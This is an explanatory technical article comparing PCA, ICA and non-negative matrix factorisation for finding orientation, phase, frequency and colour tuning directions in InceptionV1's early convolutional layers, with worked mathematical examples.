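# Linear decompositions for finding tuning directions in early convolutional layers

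## Tuning dimensions and early convolutional layers

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which computes many small pattern-matching scores from the previous layer's output. In networks trained on photographs, the first layers come to respond to simple features, such as edges at some angle, stripes of some width, or borders between two colours. Vision scientists describe these responses by a few attributes of the stimulus, chiefly spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are), orientation, phase (where the light and dark parts fall) and colour contrast. A layer outputs one number per neuron at every place in the image, and a researcher has to work out how these numbers relate to the attributes.

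Linear methods, which identify weighted combinations of neurons, are the simplest tools for finding tuning dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the combinations with the most variance, and independent component analysis (ICA) chooses those that are as statistically independent as possible. Whether either method recovers frequency, orientation, phase and colour depends on what the layer computes and on what counts as recovering them.

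### From an image to activation vectors

The main test case is InceptionV1, a classifier that *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented as GoogLeNet. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer, which later researchers call conv2d0, has 64 filters. Each filter has a 7-by-7 patch of weights for each of the three colour channels, or 147 weights in total. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this. Each filter produces a 112-by-112 map of scores, and all 64 together produce a 112-by-112-by-64 block.

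The 64 scores at one position in that block form an activation vector. A single photograph produces more than twelve thousand activation vectors for conv2d0, one for each position. The space of all possible activation vectors, with one axis per filter, is the layer's activation space. In this literature, a "neuron" usually means one filter at all its positions, which is also called a channel.

A linear decomposition doesn't need the activation vector from every position in every image. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) took a million images and kept one vector from each, at a random position away from the border, because vectors from the centre alone would over-represent whatever tends to be in the middle of photographs. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) sampled ten positions per image and favoured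 those with strong responses, since most positions, such as plain background, give small ones. These choices matter because a linear method uses only the vectors it is given, and the two sampling methods produce sets of vectors with different statistics.

Before the scores leave the layer, the network applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces each score x with max(x, 0). This leaves positive scores unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Szegedy and colleagues used it after every convolution. Activation vectors therefore have no negative entries and all lie in one corner of activation space, many of them close to the origin.

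The raw score of a filter with a striped pattern can be written as r·cos φ, where r is the strength of the matching stripes in the image and φ is their offset from the filter's own stripes. After the ReLU, the score is r·max(cos φ, 0), so the neuron outputs zero for half of all possible offsets. The ReLU leaves r unchanged and affects only the factor that depends on φ, which is why *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) treats the rectifier as a filter on phase.

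A network can recover the half of a filter's response that rectification discards by learning a second filter that is the negative of the first. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for such pairs in AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. They matched each filter with the one most opposite to it, measured by cosine similarity, where −1 means an exact opposite and 0 means no relation. In the first layer these values were centred clearly below zero, while for random filters they were only slightly below it. The effect faded over the five convolutional layers. When they changed the activation so that each filter outputs its positive and negative parts separately, the pairing disappeared. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, a modified network with half the filters and half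 the parameters had an error rate of 8.37%, against 9.17% for the ordinary one. This is fairly good evidence that the pairs compensate for rectification and aren't an accident of one training run.

### What a direction is

A direction in activation space is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron. An activation vector's coordinate along that direction is the weighted sum of its entries. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

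A pair of opposite filters shows why other directions are useful. If h is the raw score of one filter, the two neurons output h₊ = max(h, 0) and h₋ = max(−h, 0) after rectification, and at least one of them is always zero. The weights (1, −1) give h₊ − h₋ = h, the original signed score, as *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) sets out. Along this direction, the stimulus changes from, for example, an edge with light on the left, through no edge, to an edge with light on the right. The weights (1, 1) give h₊ + h₋ = |h|, the strength of the edge regardless of its polarity, meaning which side is light.

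InceptionV1 itself computes with directions. After conv2d0, a pooling step halves the grid to 56 by 56. The next layer, conv2d1, has 64 filters of size 1 by 1, each of which takes a weighted sum of the 64 pooled conv2d0 channels at a single position. Each conv2d1 neuron therefore measures the pooled conv2d0 activations along one direction and rectifies the result.

### Tuning dimensions

The term "tuning" comes from neuroscience. To learn what a cell in the visual cortex responds to, a physiologist can show the animal striped gratings that differ only in orientation and plot the cell's response against orientation. This plot is called a tuning curve. When many cells have tuning curves over the same attribute but peak at different values, that attribute compactly describes the whole group. Dey and colleagues define a tuning dimension as a stimulus attribute that accounts for much of the variance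 in a group of neurons' activations. They note that biologists have tended to find such dimensions through decades of trial and error. In InceptionV1, researchers had found a few by hand, including curve orientation, which explains the responses of a set of curve-detecting neurons in several layers.

Dey and colleagues call each direction that a method returns a tuning dimension, but a tuning dimension is a property of images and a direction is a set of weights on neurons, so whether the two match has to be established. How much variance an attribute explains also depends on the stimuli. In a laboratory set of gratings, the experimenter decides how much orientation varies and holds everything else constant. In a million photographs, contrast, frequency, orientation and colour all vary at once, in proportions that the experimenter does not set, so an attribute that explains most of the variance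 in one set may explain little in the other.

### Frequency, orientation and phase in the Gabor filter

The standard model of an edge- or stripe-detecting filter is the Gabor filter, a patch of stripes under a bell-shaped envelope. In the form that Dey and colleagues use, the weight at pixel (x, y) is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The exponential is the envelope: it is largest at the centre and fades outwards, with σ setting its width and γ its elongation. The cosine supplies the stripes.

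Frequency is 1/λ, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. Raising it makes the stripes narrower, so the filter responds best to fine lines or texture, and lowering it makes the filter respond best to broad, gradual changes in brightness. Only a few cycles fit in a 7-pixel filter. At 0.2 cycles per pixel, one cycle takes up five of the seven pixels.

Changing the orientation θ rotates the whole pattern. At θ = 0, the stripes are vertical and the filter responds best to vertical edges; at 90 degrees, the stripes and the preferred edges are horizontal.

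Changing the phase ψ slides the stripes sideways while the envelope stays in place. At ψ = 0, a light bar runs through the centre with dark on either side. At 90 degrees, the centre falls on the boundary between a light bar and a dark bar, and at −90 degrees the two bars are swapped. Adding 180 degrees to any phase multiplies the filter by −1, which produces the opposite-sign partner described above.

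A single filter cannot measure phase, because a weak pattern at the best phase and a strong pattern at a poor phase can give the same score. Engineers solve this with a quadrature pair, two filters that differ in phase by 90 degrees. The MIT textbook chapter *Filter Banks* introduces the pair as cosine and sine versions of one Gabor function. For a pattern with strength r and phase φ, the two filters' raw scores are close to r·cos φ and r·sin φ, which together determine both r and φ.

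The three labels are also not quite independent. Rotating an edge filter (ψ = 90 degrees) by 180 degrees keeps its stripes at the same angle but swaps light and dark, which is equivalent to adding 180 degrees of phase. Rotating a bar filter (ψ = 0) by 180 degrees changes nothing. Researchers therefore usually limit orientation to a 180-degree range and use phase to represent an edge's polarity.

### Colour opponency

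*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) takes its definition of opponency from physiology. A cell is opponent if one stimulus excites it and another from the same range inhibits it, and colour opponent if those stimuli differ in colour. The classic examples are cells in the primate lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex. Red light excites some of these cells and green light inhibits them, or the reverse, and blue and yellow light have the same opposing effects on others.

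Harris and colleagues apply the definition to a network by taking a neuron's response to a black image as its baseline and feeding in every whole-number hue on the colour wheel. A neuron is colour opponent if its response rises above the baseline for some hues and falls below it for others. They require inhibition because a neuron that is active for both red and cyan may respond to either colour without distinguishing between them. After rectification, a neuron's output cannot fall below zero, so different degrees of inhibition can look alike. Harris and colleagues therefore use the score before the ReLU to find the hue that inhibits a neuron most.

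There is no reason to expect a network's colour pairs to match those of the primate eye, because the network receives red, green and blue pixel values rather than signals from cone cells. Dey and colleagues identified four contrasts from the colour neurons of conv2d0: green/purple, orange/blue, green/red and blue/red.

### The hand-made families in InceptionV1

In 2020, Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1's first five layers by hand, including those colour neurons and the edge neurons beside them. They grouped the neurons into families by what they appeared to detect, using synthetic images and photographs that excite each neuron, and its connections to the layers on either side.

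Most of the 64 filters in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. Dey and colleagues count 28 Gabor filters. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a short write-up of the classification, reports that 85% of the layer detects either lines or contrasting colours, which implies about 26 colour-contrast neurons and about ten uncategorised ones. The Gabor filters mostly come in pairs of opposite sign, as in AlexNet. They are less tidy than those in later networks, possibly because training signals reached the early layers of this 2014 model poorly.

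The list for conv2d1 is longer: low frequency, Gabor, colour contrast, complex Gabor, multicolour, colour, hatch and uncategorised. Like a simple Gabor filter, a complex Gabor neuron responds to edges near one orientation, but its response depends little on the edge's exact position or on which side is light. This is because the neuron has positive weights on several conv2d0 Gabor filters of similar orientation, including opposite-sign partners, so it adds h₊ and h₋ where a phase-sensitive neuron would subtract them. The sum preserves frequency and orientation but discards most of the phase information.

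The families are provisional: Olah's team called them working categories, thought some were real and others merely convenient, and spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. Dynamically Typed repeats their concern that the scheme could be useful to people and still somewhat arbitrary. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, for example, had stayed uncategorised. In Gorton's later work, a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a learned list of directions) split the neuron's activity into several features: brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Gorton presents this as an example, not a systematic result, but it suggests that at least some of what the layer represents lies along directions that a list of single neurons would miss.

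### Three standards for recovering a tuning dimension

Suppose PCA or ICA returns sixteen components for conv2d0, and someone reports that the method has recovered orientation. What would make that true?

On the strictest reading, one component tracks one attribute. For example, the coordinate along an orientation component changes steadily as a grating's orientation changes, but stays roughly constant when its frequency, phase or colour changes. This can be checked with synthetic gratings.

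On a looser reading, a few components jointly span the attribute. Orientation, for instance, only has to be recoverable from two or three coordinates together, and no single coordinate has to follow it. This requirement is more natural for circular attributes. For example, phase can be recovered from the two scores of a quadrature pair, but not from either one alone.

The third standard is a person's judgement. Dey and colleagues take up to 32 points between the lowest and highest observed values along a component, convert each point back to an activation vector, and adjust an image until its activation vectors at every position point in the same direction as that vector. A person then looks at the images in order and describes what changes. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that this method has no quantitative metric and that people most readily notice the attribute they hope to find.

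A component can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose its coordinate follows cos 2θ, which is high for vertical stripes and low for horizontal ones. A viewer would see the stripes change from vertical to horizontal and label the component "orientation". But the coordinate is zero for stripes tilted 45 degrees either left or right, so the component fails the one-to-one test. It passes the joint test only if the method also returns something like sin 2θ. Similarly, if two components jointly span phase, rotating them within their common plane doesn't affect the joint test, because the plane stays the same. But the images a viewer sees at the ends of each component may look quite different after the rotation. In conv2d0, the first ICA component that Dey and colleagues display shows vertical edges of increasing frequency. By eye that is a frequency dimension, but the images don't show whether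 the coordinate also follows the frequency of horizontal edges.

The image-making step matches the angle of the target vector and ignores its length, so two vectors that differ only in length yield the same target, and a component that mainly tracks contrast can be hard to recognise. Far enough along a component, the converted vector may also contain negative entries, which no image can produce in a rectified layer. The step then produces the nearest image it can, and the viewer can't tell from the picture that the target was unreachable.

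## How PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorisation choose their directions

Take a table of activation vectors with one row per sampled position and one column per neuron. For conv2d0, that might mean a million rows and 64 columns. PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) all rebuild each row approximately as a weighted sum of n fixed directions:

x ≈ m + s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Here x is one activation vector (a row of the table), the a's are directions shared by all rows, the s's are this row's coordinates along those directions, and m is the mean of all the rows, which NMF leaves out. Many sets of directions reconstruct the table equally well, so each method needs another rule to choose one. PCA uses variance, ICA uses statistical independence, and NMF requires the directions and coordinates to be non-negative.

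### Principal component analysis

The first principal component is the set of weights w that maximises the variance of the coordinate w·x, subject to w having length 1. Without the limit on length there would be no maximum, because doubling every weight quadruples the variance. Each later component maximises the variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

The computation takes four steps:

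1. Subtract the mean from every activation vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C. For conv2d0 this is a 64-by-64 table in which entry (i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the vectors that C stretches or shrinks without turning: Cw = λw.
4. Sort them by their eigenvalues λ, largest first, and keep the first n.

This works because the variance along w is wᵀCw. Among unit vectors, this variance is stationary exactly where Cw = λw, and its value there is λ. The eigenvalues are therefore the variances of the components. The resulting coordinates are also uncorrelated.

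PCA finds n directions that rebuild the data with the smallest possible squared error, as Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) explain in *Natural Image Statistics*. But any rotation of those directions within the space they span rebuilds the data just as well, so good compression is no evidence that the individual axes mean anything. According to the textbook, the second component has no special property of its own and only maximises the variance left over by the first.

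The axes can also be undefined. If two components s₁ and s₂ have the same variance, then every mixture q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ with q₁² + q₂² = 1 has that variance too, so maximising variance doesn't single out one of them. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal in practice, but when they are close, the directions PCA finds depend heavily on the random sample. Hyvärinen and colleagues ran PCA on ten random samples of 32-by-32-pixel patches from natural images. The first component looked much the same every time, but the 100th was a different pattern in each run. The subspace spanned by the leading components varies far less between samples, because mixing two of those components gives a direction in the same subspace.

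The scale of each neuron's responses also affects the directions PCA chooses. PCA in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, centres each feature but does not rescale it (*Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, scikit-learn user guide). If one filter's weights all doubled, the neuron would respond to the same patterns, but its variance would quadruple and the leading component would tilt towards it.

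### Independent component analysis

ICA starts from a model of how the data arose. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the standard illustration of a room with two speakers and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. The model is x = As, where x holds the recordings, s holds the unknown sources, and the columns of the unknown mixing matrix A are the directions. In a network layer, each neuron corresponds to a microphone.

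The ICA model requires independent sources, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja, a pair of variables takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. Their correlation is zero, but whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. PCA can't detect this dependence because it uses only variances and covariances.

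FastICA, the algorithm that scikit-learn provides, centres the data and then whitens it. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. With the eigenvectors of C as the columns of E and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of D, one way to do this is

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

Whitening amounts to running PCA and dividing each component by its standard deviation. If the sources also have variance 1, the mixing matrix that links them to the whitened data z has to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the sources but can't stretch or skew them. ICA then has to find n(n−1)/2 angles instead of n² weights, or 120 instead of 256 for 16 components. Whitening can't narrow the search further, because any rotation of white data is also white.

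ICA chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The central limit theorem motivates this choice, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution than the variables themselves. A direction that mixes two sources therefore usually gives a more Gaussian coordinate than a direction that isolates one.

The simplest measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, E[y⁴] − 3 for a coordinate y with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a sparse variable, one that is usually near zero and occasionally large. A few extreme values can dominate the fourth power. Negentropy is a more principled measure. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all variables with a given variance, and negentropy is the difference between that maximum and the coordinate's entropy. For uncorrelated coordinates of variance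 1, the mutual information between them equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies, so the axes that make the coordinates least Gaussian also make them least dependent. Negentropy is hard to estimate from data, so FastICA usually uses an approximation based on the average of log cosh(y), which grows much more slowly than y⁴.

For a single direction w in the whitened space, the algorithm runs as follows:

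1. Start from a random w of length 1.
2. Replace w with the average of z·tanh(w·z) over the data, minus w times the average of the derivative of tanh at w·z.
3. Rescale w to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until w stops turning.

The algorithm can find several directions either one at a time, keeping each new one perpendicular to those already found, or all together, making the whole set perpendicular after each update. The joint update is scikit-learn's default.

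Pierre Comon showed in his 1994 paper on ICA that if the model holds, A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, then the sources are determined up to their order, sign and scale. Two Gaussian sources cannot be separated from each other because, after whitening, their joint distribution looks the same from every angle. A single Gaussian source can still be identified, since the other sources fix their own axes and leave only one direction for it.

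PCA orders its components by variance, with the largest first. The order of ICA components is arbitrary, so the first ICA component that Dey and colleagues show for conv2d0 is not necessarily more important than the sixth. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so a component along which stripes become finer could equally be shown as one along which they become coarser.

All of this depends on the model x = As. FastICA returns directions even when there are no independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that the data's coordinates along these directions are still strongly non-Gaussian, and that statisticians had long searched for such directions under the name "projection pursuit". The directions may be interesting, but the theorem no longer shows that they correspond to causes of the data.

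### Two sources at 45 degrees

A case with two neurons shows how PCA and ICA come apart. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, sparse sources of variance 1. The first acts along 0°, the direction (1, 0), and the second along 45°, the direction (0.71, 0.71). The neurons' outputs are then

x₁ = s₁ + 0.71 s₂
x₂ = 0.71 s₂

The sources are sparse, so usually at most one is large at a time. A scatter plot of x₂ against x₁ therefore looks like a skewed cross, with one arm along 0° and the other along 45°.

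Each source adds its own part to the covariance matrix. The source at 0° contributes [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and the source at 45° contributes [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], which gives

C = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

The eigenvalues of C add up to 2 (the sum of the diagonal) and multiply to 0.5 (the determinant), so they are 1 ± √0.5, or 1.71 and 0.29. The eigenvectors lie at 22.5° and 112.5°. PCA therefore puts its first axis midway between the arms of the cross, where there are few points, and its second at right angles to the first. The coordinates along these axes are 0.92(s₁ + s₂) and 0.38(s₂ − s₁), which are scaled versions of the sum and difference of the sources. The sum accounts for 85% of the variance.

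Whitening divides these coordinates by their standard deviations, 1.31 and 0.54, which leaves

z₁ = 0.71(s₁ + s₂)
z₂ = 0.71(s₂ − s₁)

The sources now lie at −45° and +45° in the plane of z₁ and z₂. Whitening has widened the angle between them from 45° to 90°, and ICA still has to find one rotation.

Kurtosis can be used to find the rotation that aligns the axes with the sources. Hyvärinen and Oja use two rules: the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies its kurtosis by the fourth power of that constant. If both sources have kurtosis κ, then a coordinate s₁cos α + s₂sin α has kurtosis κ(cos⁴α + sin⁴α). This equals κ when α is 0° or 90°, where the coordinate is a single source, and falls to κ/2 at 45°. For sources with a Laplace distribution, a common model of sparse data, the values are 3 and 1.5. In this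 example, the whitened principal components lie at the 45° minimum, as far from the sources as a rotation can take them. If the sources were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be zero at every angle.

After finding the peak, ICA converts its axes back to the original plane and returns 0° and 45°. These axes are perpendicular in the whitened space but not in the activation space. Dey and colleagues describe ICA as free of PCA's orthogonality constraint. This is true of the directions in activation space, but FastICA imposes the same constraint after whitening.

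When axes are oblique, unlike PCA's, the weights used to measure a source differ from the direction along which the source acts. In this example, x₁ − x₂ gives s₁ because the subtraction cancels the contribution of s₂. These weights point along −45°, but changing s₁ changes only x₁. According to the *FastICA* reference page, scikit-learn stores the measuring weights as the rows of `components_` and the directions of action, here 0° and 45°, as the columns of `mixing_`. Dey and colleagues also move along the columns of `mixing_`, starting from the mean vector at coordinate zero, when they convert points along a component back into activation vectors. The resulting picture therefore shows what changes as the coordinate changes, not which neurons are used to compute it.

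The scikit-learn example *FastICA on 2D point clouds* makes the same comparison with 20,000 simulated points, whose sources act along 0° and about 63°. The sources have such heavy tails that their true variance is infinite. This produces clear arms in the plot, but it also means there is no exact covariance matrix to work out by hand.

PCA recovers the sources only when they act at right angles and have different variances. The eigenvectors of C are then the source directions, and no rotation is needed. If the sources act at right angles but have equal variances, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and PCA can return any axes. ICA still finds the right ones if at most one source is Gaussian.

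### The same subspace with different axes

When FastICA is run with fewer components than neurons, it first discards the same part of the data that PCA does. According to the scikit-learn reference page, the whitening matrix "projects data onto the first n_components principal components". FastICA then finds independent directions by rotation within that projection.

For n components, let the columns of Eₙ be the first n eigenvectors and the diagonal of Dₙ their eigenvalues, and let R be the rotation that FastICA finds. Apart from constants of scale, the stored matrices are

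measuring weights: R Dₙ^(−1/2) Eₙᵀ
directions of action: Eₙ Dₙ^(1/2) Rᵀ

For conv2d0 with 16 components, Eₙ is 64 by 16 and R is 16 by 16. Every ICA direction is a mixture of the 16 columns of Eₙ, so it lies in the span of the first 16 principal components. Multiplying the directions by the measuring weights gives the matrix that turns an activation vector into its reconstruction. In this product, R and Dₙ cancel, leaving EₙEₙᵀ, which is PCA's reconstruction matrix.

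PCA and ICA with the same number of components keep the same subspace, so they explain the same share of the variance and make the same reconstruction errors. They differ only in their axes within that subspace. Dey and colleagues used scikit-learn for both methods, and with its standard whitening, this holds for their comparison. Both methods therefore retain the same information, even if only one appears to recover orientation. Any quantity that is a linear function of the 16 ICA coordinates is also a linear function of the 16 PCA coordinates. The methods can still differ on the stricter standard, which requires a single component to follow a single attribute, and in what a person sees along each axis.

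The shared first step also limits ICA. An independent source with little variance may lie mostly outside the leading principal components, and no later rotation can recover it. With n = 1 in the two-neuron example, FastICA keeps only the first principal component and has nothing to rotate, so it returns 22.5°, which matches neither source's direction.

Reducing the dimension before running ICA is still common. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend dropping the directions with very small eigenvalues, since this often removes noise and keeps ICA from overfitting the sample. When they analysed weekly cash flow in 40 shops of a retail chain over 140 weeks, they kept five principal components before running FastICA. One of the resulting components followed sudden changes such as Christmas, and another followed slower seasonal variation. Whether it is sensible to reduce a 64-neuron layer to 16 dimensions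 depends on how much variance the attributes of interest carry.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF applies when the data contain no negative numbers, as with activations after a ReLU. It approximates the whole table X as a product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ WH, with every entry of W and H at least zero

For a million activation vectors, 64 neurons and n components, W has a million rows and n columns, and H has n rows and 64 columns. Each row of H is a direction, and each row of W holds one activation vector's coordinates along those directions. In its usual form, NMF minimises half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of X and WH.

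Since no formula gives the answer directly, the algorithm improves the two tables in turn:

1. Fill W and H with non-negative starting values.
2. Hold H fixed and adjust W to reduce the error, without letting any entry go below zero.
3. Hold W fixed and adjust H in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling appreciably.

scikit-learn offers two ways of making the adjustments. Coordinate descent improves small groups of entries while holding the rest still. Multiplicative updating multiplies each entry by a non-negative ratio; for H, this is the matching entry of WᵀX divided by that of WᵀWH. An entry that starts at zero then stays at zero for good. The scikit-learn user guide warns that the two solvers may reach different solutions even when they minimise the same error, and that the starting values have a great effect on the outcome.

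The sign constraint gives NMF components a different geometry from those of PCA and ICA. NMF coordinates are measured from the origin instead of the mean and can't be negative, so components can add activity but never cancel it. An NMF component can't be the signed score of an opposite-sign pair of neurons, h₊ − h₋, because that score needs a negative weight. NMF must therefore represent the two polarities of an edge as two separate parts.

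Like ICA, NMF doesn't determine the order or scale of its components, and it may not determine their directions either. If two neurons produce activation vectors at every angle between 20° and 70°, any NMF direction from 0° to 20°, paired with any from 70° to 90°, can rebuild all the vectors exactly with non-negative coordinates, and the objective doesn't favour any of these pairs. If the vectors extend to 0° and 90°, the only possible pair is the two axes. For two neurons, then, an exact factorisation is unique if some activation vectors have a zero for one neuron and others have a zero for the other. The conditions are more complicated in higher dimensions, but they also require enough zeros in the right places in the directions, the coordinates or both.

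### Locally linear embedding

Dey and colleagues also tried locally linear embedding (LLE), a nonlinear method that can flatten a curved sheet that no plane fits well. LLE finds each activation vector's nearest neighbours and the weights that best rebuild the vector from them. It then places the points in an n-dimensional space so that the same weights rebuild each point from the same neighbours as accurately as possible.

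However, an LLE coordinate has no fixed set of neuron weights. A step along it may raise one group of neurons in one part of activation space and a different group elsewhere, so it is not a direction in the sense used for PCA, ICA and NMF. The basic algorithm also gives no formula for turning a new point in the n-dimensional space back into an activation vector, which is necessary for drawing pictures along a coordinate.

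### What rectified activations do to the assumptions

If a layer's raw scores are a linear mixture As of independent sources s, the layer's output is max(As, 0), which is not a linear mixture. Comon's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the output, however sparse the sources are.

One opposite-sign pair is enough to show the effect. Let the raw score h have a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The neurons output h₊ and h₋, each with variance 0.375, and since they are never active together, their covariance is −0.125. The methods then give these directions:

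| Method | Directions, as weights on (h₊, h₋) | What the coordinates measure |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | Signed score; strength regardless of polarity |
| ICA, with kurtosis as the measure | (0.99, −0.17) and (−0.17, 0.99) | Mostly one neuron each |
| NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Exactly one neuron each |

PCA recombines the two neurons into the signed score that existed before rectification. This component has a variance of 0.5, and the other component, the score's strength, has a variance of 0.25. The two are uncorrelated but far from independent, because the strength determines the signed score except for its sign. The neurons aren't independent either, since activity in one rules out activity in the other, so ICA has no true sources to find and returns directions close to the single neurons. NMF returns the neurons exactly, because all the data lie on the two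 axes. PCA comes closest here to the quantity that a vision scientist would want, so independence doesn't always give the more meaningful axes. A full layer has dozens of correlated neurons, and its components need not resemble those of an isolated pair.

Contrast also makes neurons' outputs dependent, because a high-contrast patch tends to produce larger outputs in many neurons at once, which raises their covariances. If every covariance were positive, Perron's theorem would guarantee that the first principal component had only positive weights, making it a measure of overall activity. All later components would then need both positive and negative weights to be perpendicular to it. Opposite-sign pairs can have negative covariances, as above, so a real layer only tends towards this pattern. Contrast also affects ICA, because it can make two uncorrelated coordinates large at the same time,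 and no rotation entirely removes this dependence.

Rarely active neurons affect PCA and ICA in opposite ways. If a neuron outputs 1 at one position in a hundred and 0 everywhere else, its variance is about 0.01, so PCA gives it little weight. Its kurtosis is about 95, against 3 for a Laplace variable, so an ICA that used kurtosis would give it a lot of weight; log cosh gives it less. Both figures depend on how positions are sampled. If a researcher favours positions with strong responses, as Gorton did, and the same neuron is active at one sampled position in ten, its variance rises to 0.09 and its kurtosis drops to about 5.

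## What theory predicts for orientation, phase, spatial frequency and colour

A component is a straight line through activation space, so a single component can track an attribute only if the activation vector keeps moving in roughly one direction as the attribute changes. Colour contrast can behave this way, and spatial frequency does over a limited range. Orientation and phase can't, because they are angles and the activation vector returns to its starting point after a full cycle.

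A grating looks the same after a 180° rotation or a shift of one full cycle (360° of phase). Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that if the neurons' tuning curves are continuous, the activation vector returns to its starting point, tracing a closed loop. A loop mapped onto a straight line would have to retrace its path, giving different orientations the same coordinate.

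### Four neurons tuned to orientation

Suppose four neurons prefer edges at 0° (vertical), 45°, 90° and 135°, and neuron i responds to an edge at orientation θ with cos²(θ − θᵢ). Each neuron outputs 1 at its preferred orientation and 0 at right angles to it. All orientations are equally common and contrast is fixed. Because cos²a = ½ + ½ cos 2a, the responses are

r₁ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ
r₂ = ½ + ½ sin 2θ
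r₃ = ½ − ½ cos 2θ
r₄ = ½ − ½ sin 2θ

Every neuron has a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/8. The neurons for 0° and 90° always change by equal and opposite amounts, so their covariance is −1/8, and the same holds for 45° and 135°. All other covariances are zero, which gives

C = ⅛ × [[1, 0, −1, 0], [0, 1, 0, −1], [−1, 0, 1, 0], [0, −1, 0, 1]]

The eigenvalues are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, so all the variance lies in one plane. One valid pair of leading components has the weights (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71). The activation vectors have coordinates 0.71 cos 2θ and 0.71 sin 2θ along these components, so they form a circle in the plane.

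PCA therefore meets the joint standard for recovering orientation but not the one-to-one standard. Moving along the first component, which contrasts vertical with horizontal, doesn't rotate an edge. The path goes from the response to a vertical edge, (1, ½, 0, ½), to the response to a horizontal one, (0, ½, 1, ½). Its midpoint is the mean, (½, ½, ½, ½), which no single edge can produce because cos 2θ and sin 2θ are never both zero. A texture with no dominant orientation might produce it.

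Since the two eigenvalues are equal, PCA could just as well return a contrast between 20° and 110°. ICA can't identify a preferred pair of axes either, because the circle is rotationally symmetric. Every coordinate in the plane has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, so no rotation makes the coordinates less Gaussian than any other.

NMF gives a different result for the circle because its parts can't cancel. Three non-negative parts can't rebuild these responses exactly, but four can, in more than one way. The four parts could be the single neurons or the pairs of neighbours (0° with 45°, 45° with 90°, and so on). In both cases NMF covers the circle with overlapping parts and returns no orientation axis.

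A more general limit of PCA follows from Kriegeskorte and Wei's point that rotating all the activation vectors together gives each neuron a new tuning curve but leaves the distances between the vectors unchanged. PCA would find the same coordinates before and after the rotation, so they describe the shape of the loop but not which orientations individual neurons prefer.

### What gives the loop preferred axes

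Real layers don't have this perfect symmetry. For one thing, vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in photographs (Henderson and Serences, 2021, *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*). Suppose one edge in five is exactly vertical or horizontal, in equal numbers, and the rest are spread evenly over orientation. The eigenvalues in the example then change from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.30 and 0.20. PCA now has a definite first component, which contrasts vertical with horizontal, and a second that contrasts the two diagonals. ICA also gains preferred axes, but they can differ from PCA's. In this example, ICA using kurtosis would find axes midway between PCA's in the whitened plane.

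The axes in this case reflect the mix of edges in the images, since the four neurons haven't changed. That mix is probably the main influence in early layers. Henderson and Serences trained VGG-16, another image classifier, on photographs rotated by 0°, 22.5° or 45°, and the networks became best at discriminating the orientations most common in their training sets. But the effect emerged in the middle layers and grew with depth, so it is weak evidence for biased filters in a first layer. They caution that the pattern across layers may depend on their test stimuli. The bias in the photographs comes from the scenes. Lecture notes from LTCC, a graduate mathematics programme in London, describe a study of small image patches that researchers repeated with the camera tilted by 45°. The patches still favoured true vertical and horizontal over the axes of the pixel grid.

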